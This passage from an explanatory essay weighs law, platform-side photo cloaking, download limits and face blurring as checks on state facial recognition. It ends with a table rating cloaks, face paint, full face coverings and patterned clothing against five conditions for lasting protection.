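Law therefore has a mixed record as a lasting check, a test that cloaks fail. It has worked best where a court could reach the operator and individuals could sue, as in Illinois. It has been slow where the operator was abroad, and weak where the state was restricting itself. Legislators can also repeal a limit, much as an operator can respond to a cloak, but a repeal is public, and voters and courts can contest it.

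### Protection built into platforms and cameras

Wenger and colleagues think websites that host photos could protect people better than individuals can protect themselves. A platform can alter every photo it publishes, including those that friends post, and it can limit how many pictures one visitor downloads. It could also trace stolen pictures to a company's training data and expose the company.

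Platforms could cloak enough photos. If they cloaked a tenth of the 1.8 billion uploaded each day, they would pass the 50 million in the Fawkes estimate in under seven hours. Operators could still save the photos, though, and wait for a model that resists the cloak. Limits on downloading avoid this weakness because an operator can't reprocess a photo it never got. But Wenger and colleagues say that much scraping still goes undetected, and the limits can block legitimate visitors.

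A camera's owner can also remove faces before anyone else sees the pictures, as Google has done by blurring faces in Street View since 2008. Heavy blurring should protect people for longer than a cloak because it destroys information that a cloak leaves in place. But Google chose to blur faces, and a police force that installs cameras to recognise people won't do so unless a law requires it.

Platforms can change their policies, too. In 2021, Facebook announced that it would shut down its facial recognition system and delete more than a billion people's face templates. Users did not control that decision and could not stop the company from reversing it. A platform may also keep the unaltered original of every photo it cloaks, and police could demand those originals with a court order.

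### What a lasting check would need

The evidence suggests five conditions that a citizen's tool would have to meet to limit a state for years.

| Condition | Cloaked photos | Face paint, snoods and printed glasses | Full face covering | Patterned clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still works when the operator gets a newer model | No | Not reliably on recorded video | Yes, for the face | Not reliably on recorded video |
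| Works although the state has clean photos | No | Yes, if the disguise works | Yes | Doesn't hide the face |
| Police can't easily make the user stop | Yes | No | No | Mostly |
| The user can tell whether it works | No | No | Mostly | No |
| Enough people use it to affect the whole system | No | No | Only at some protests | No |

No tool meets all five. An opaque full-face covering comes closest, because it hides the face from the camera and doesn't depend on a weakness in the software. Investigators can still trace the wearer through clothes, companions and phones. It is also the easiest tool for the state to ban, so how long it remains useful depends largely on the law.
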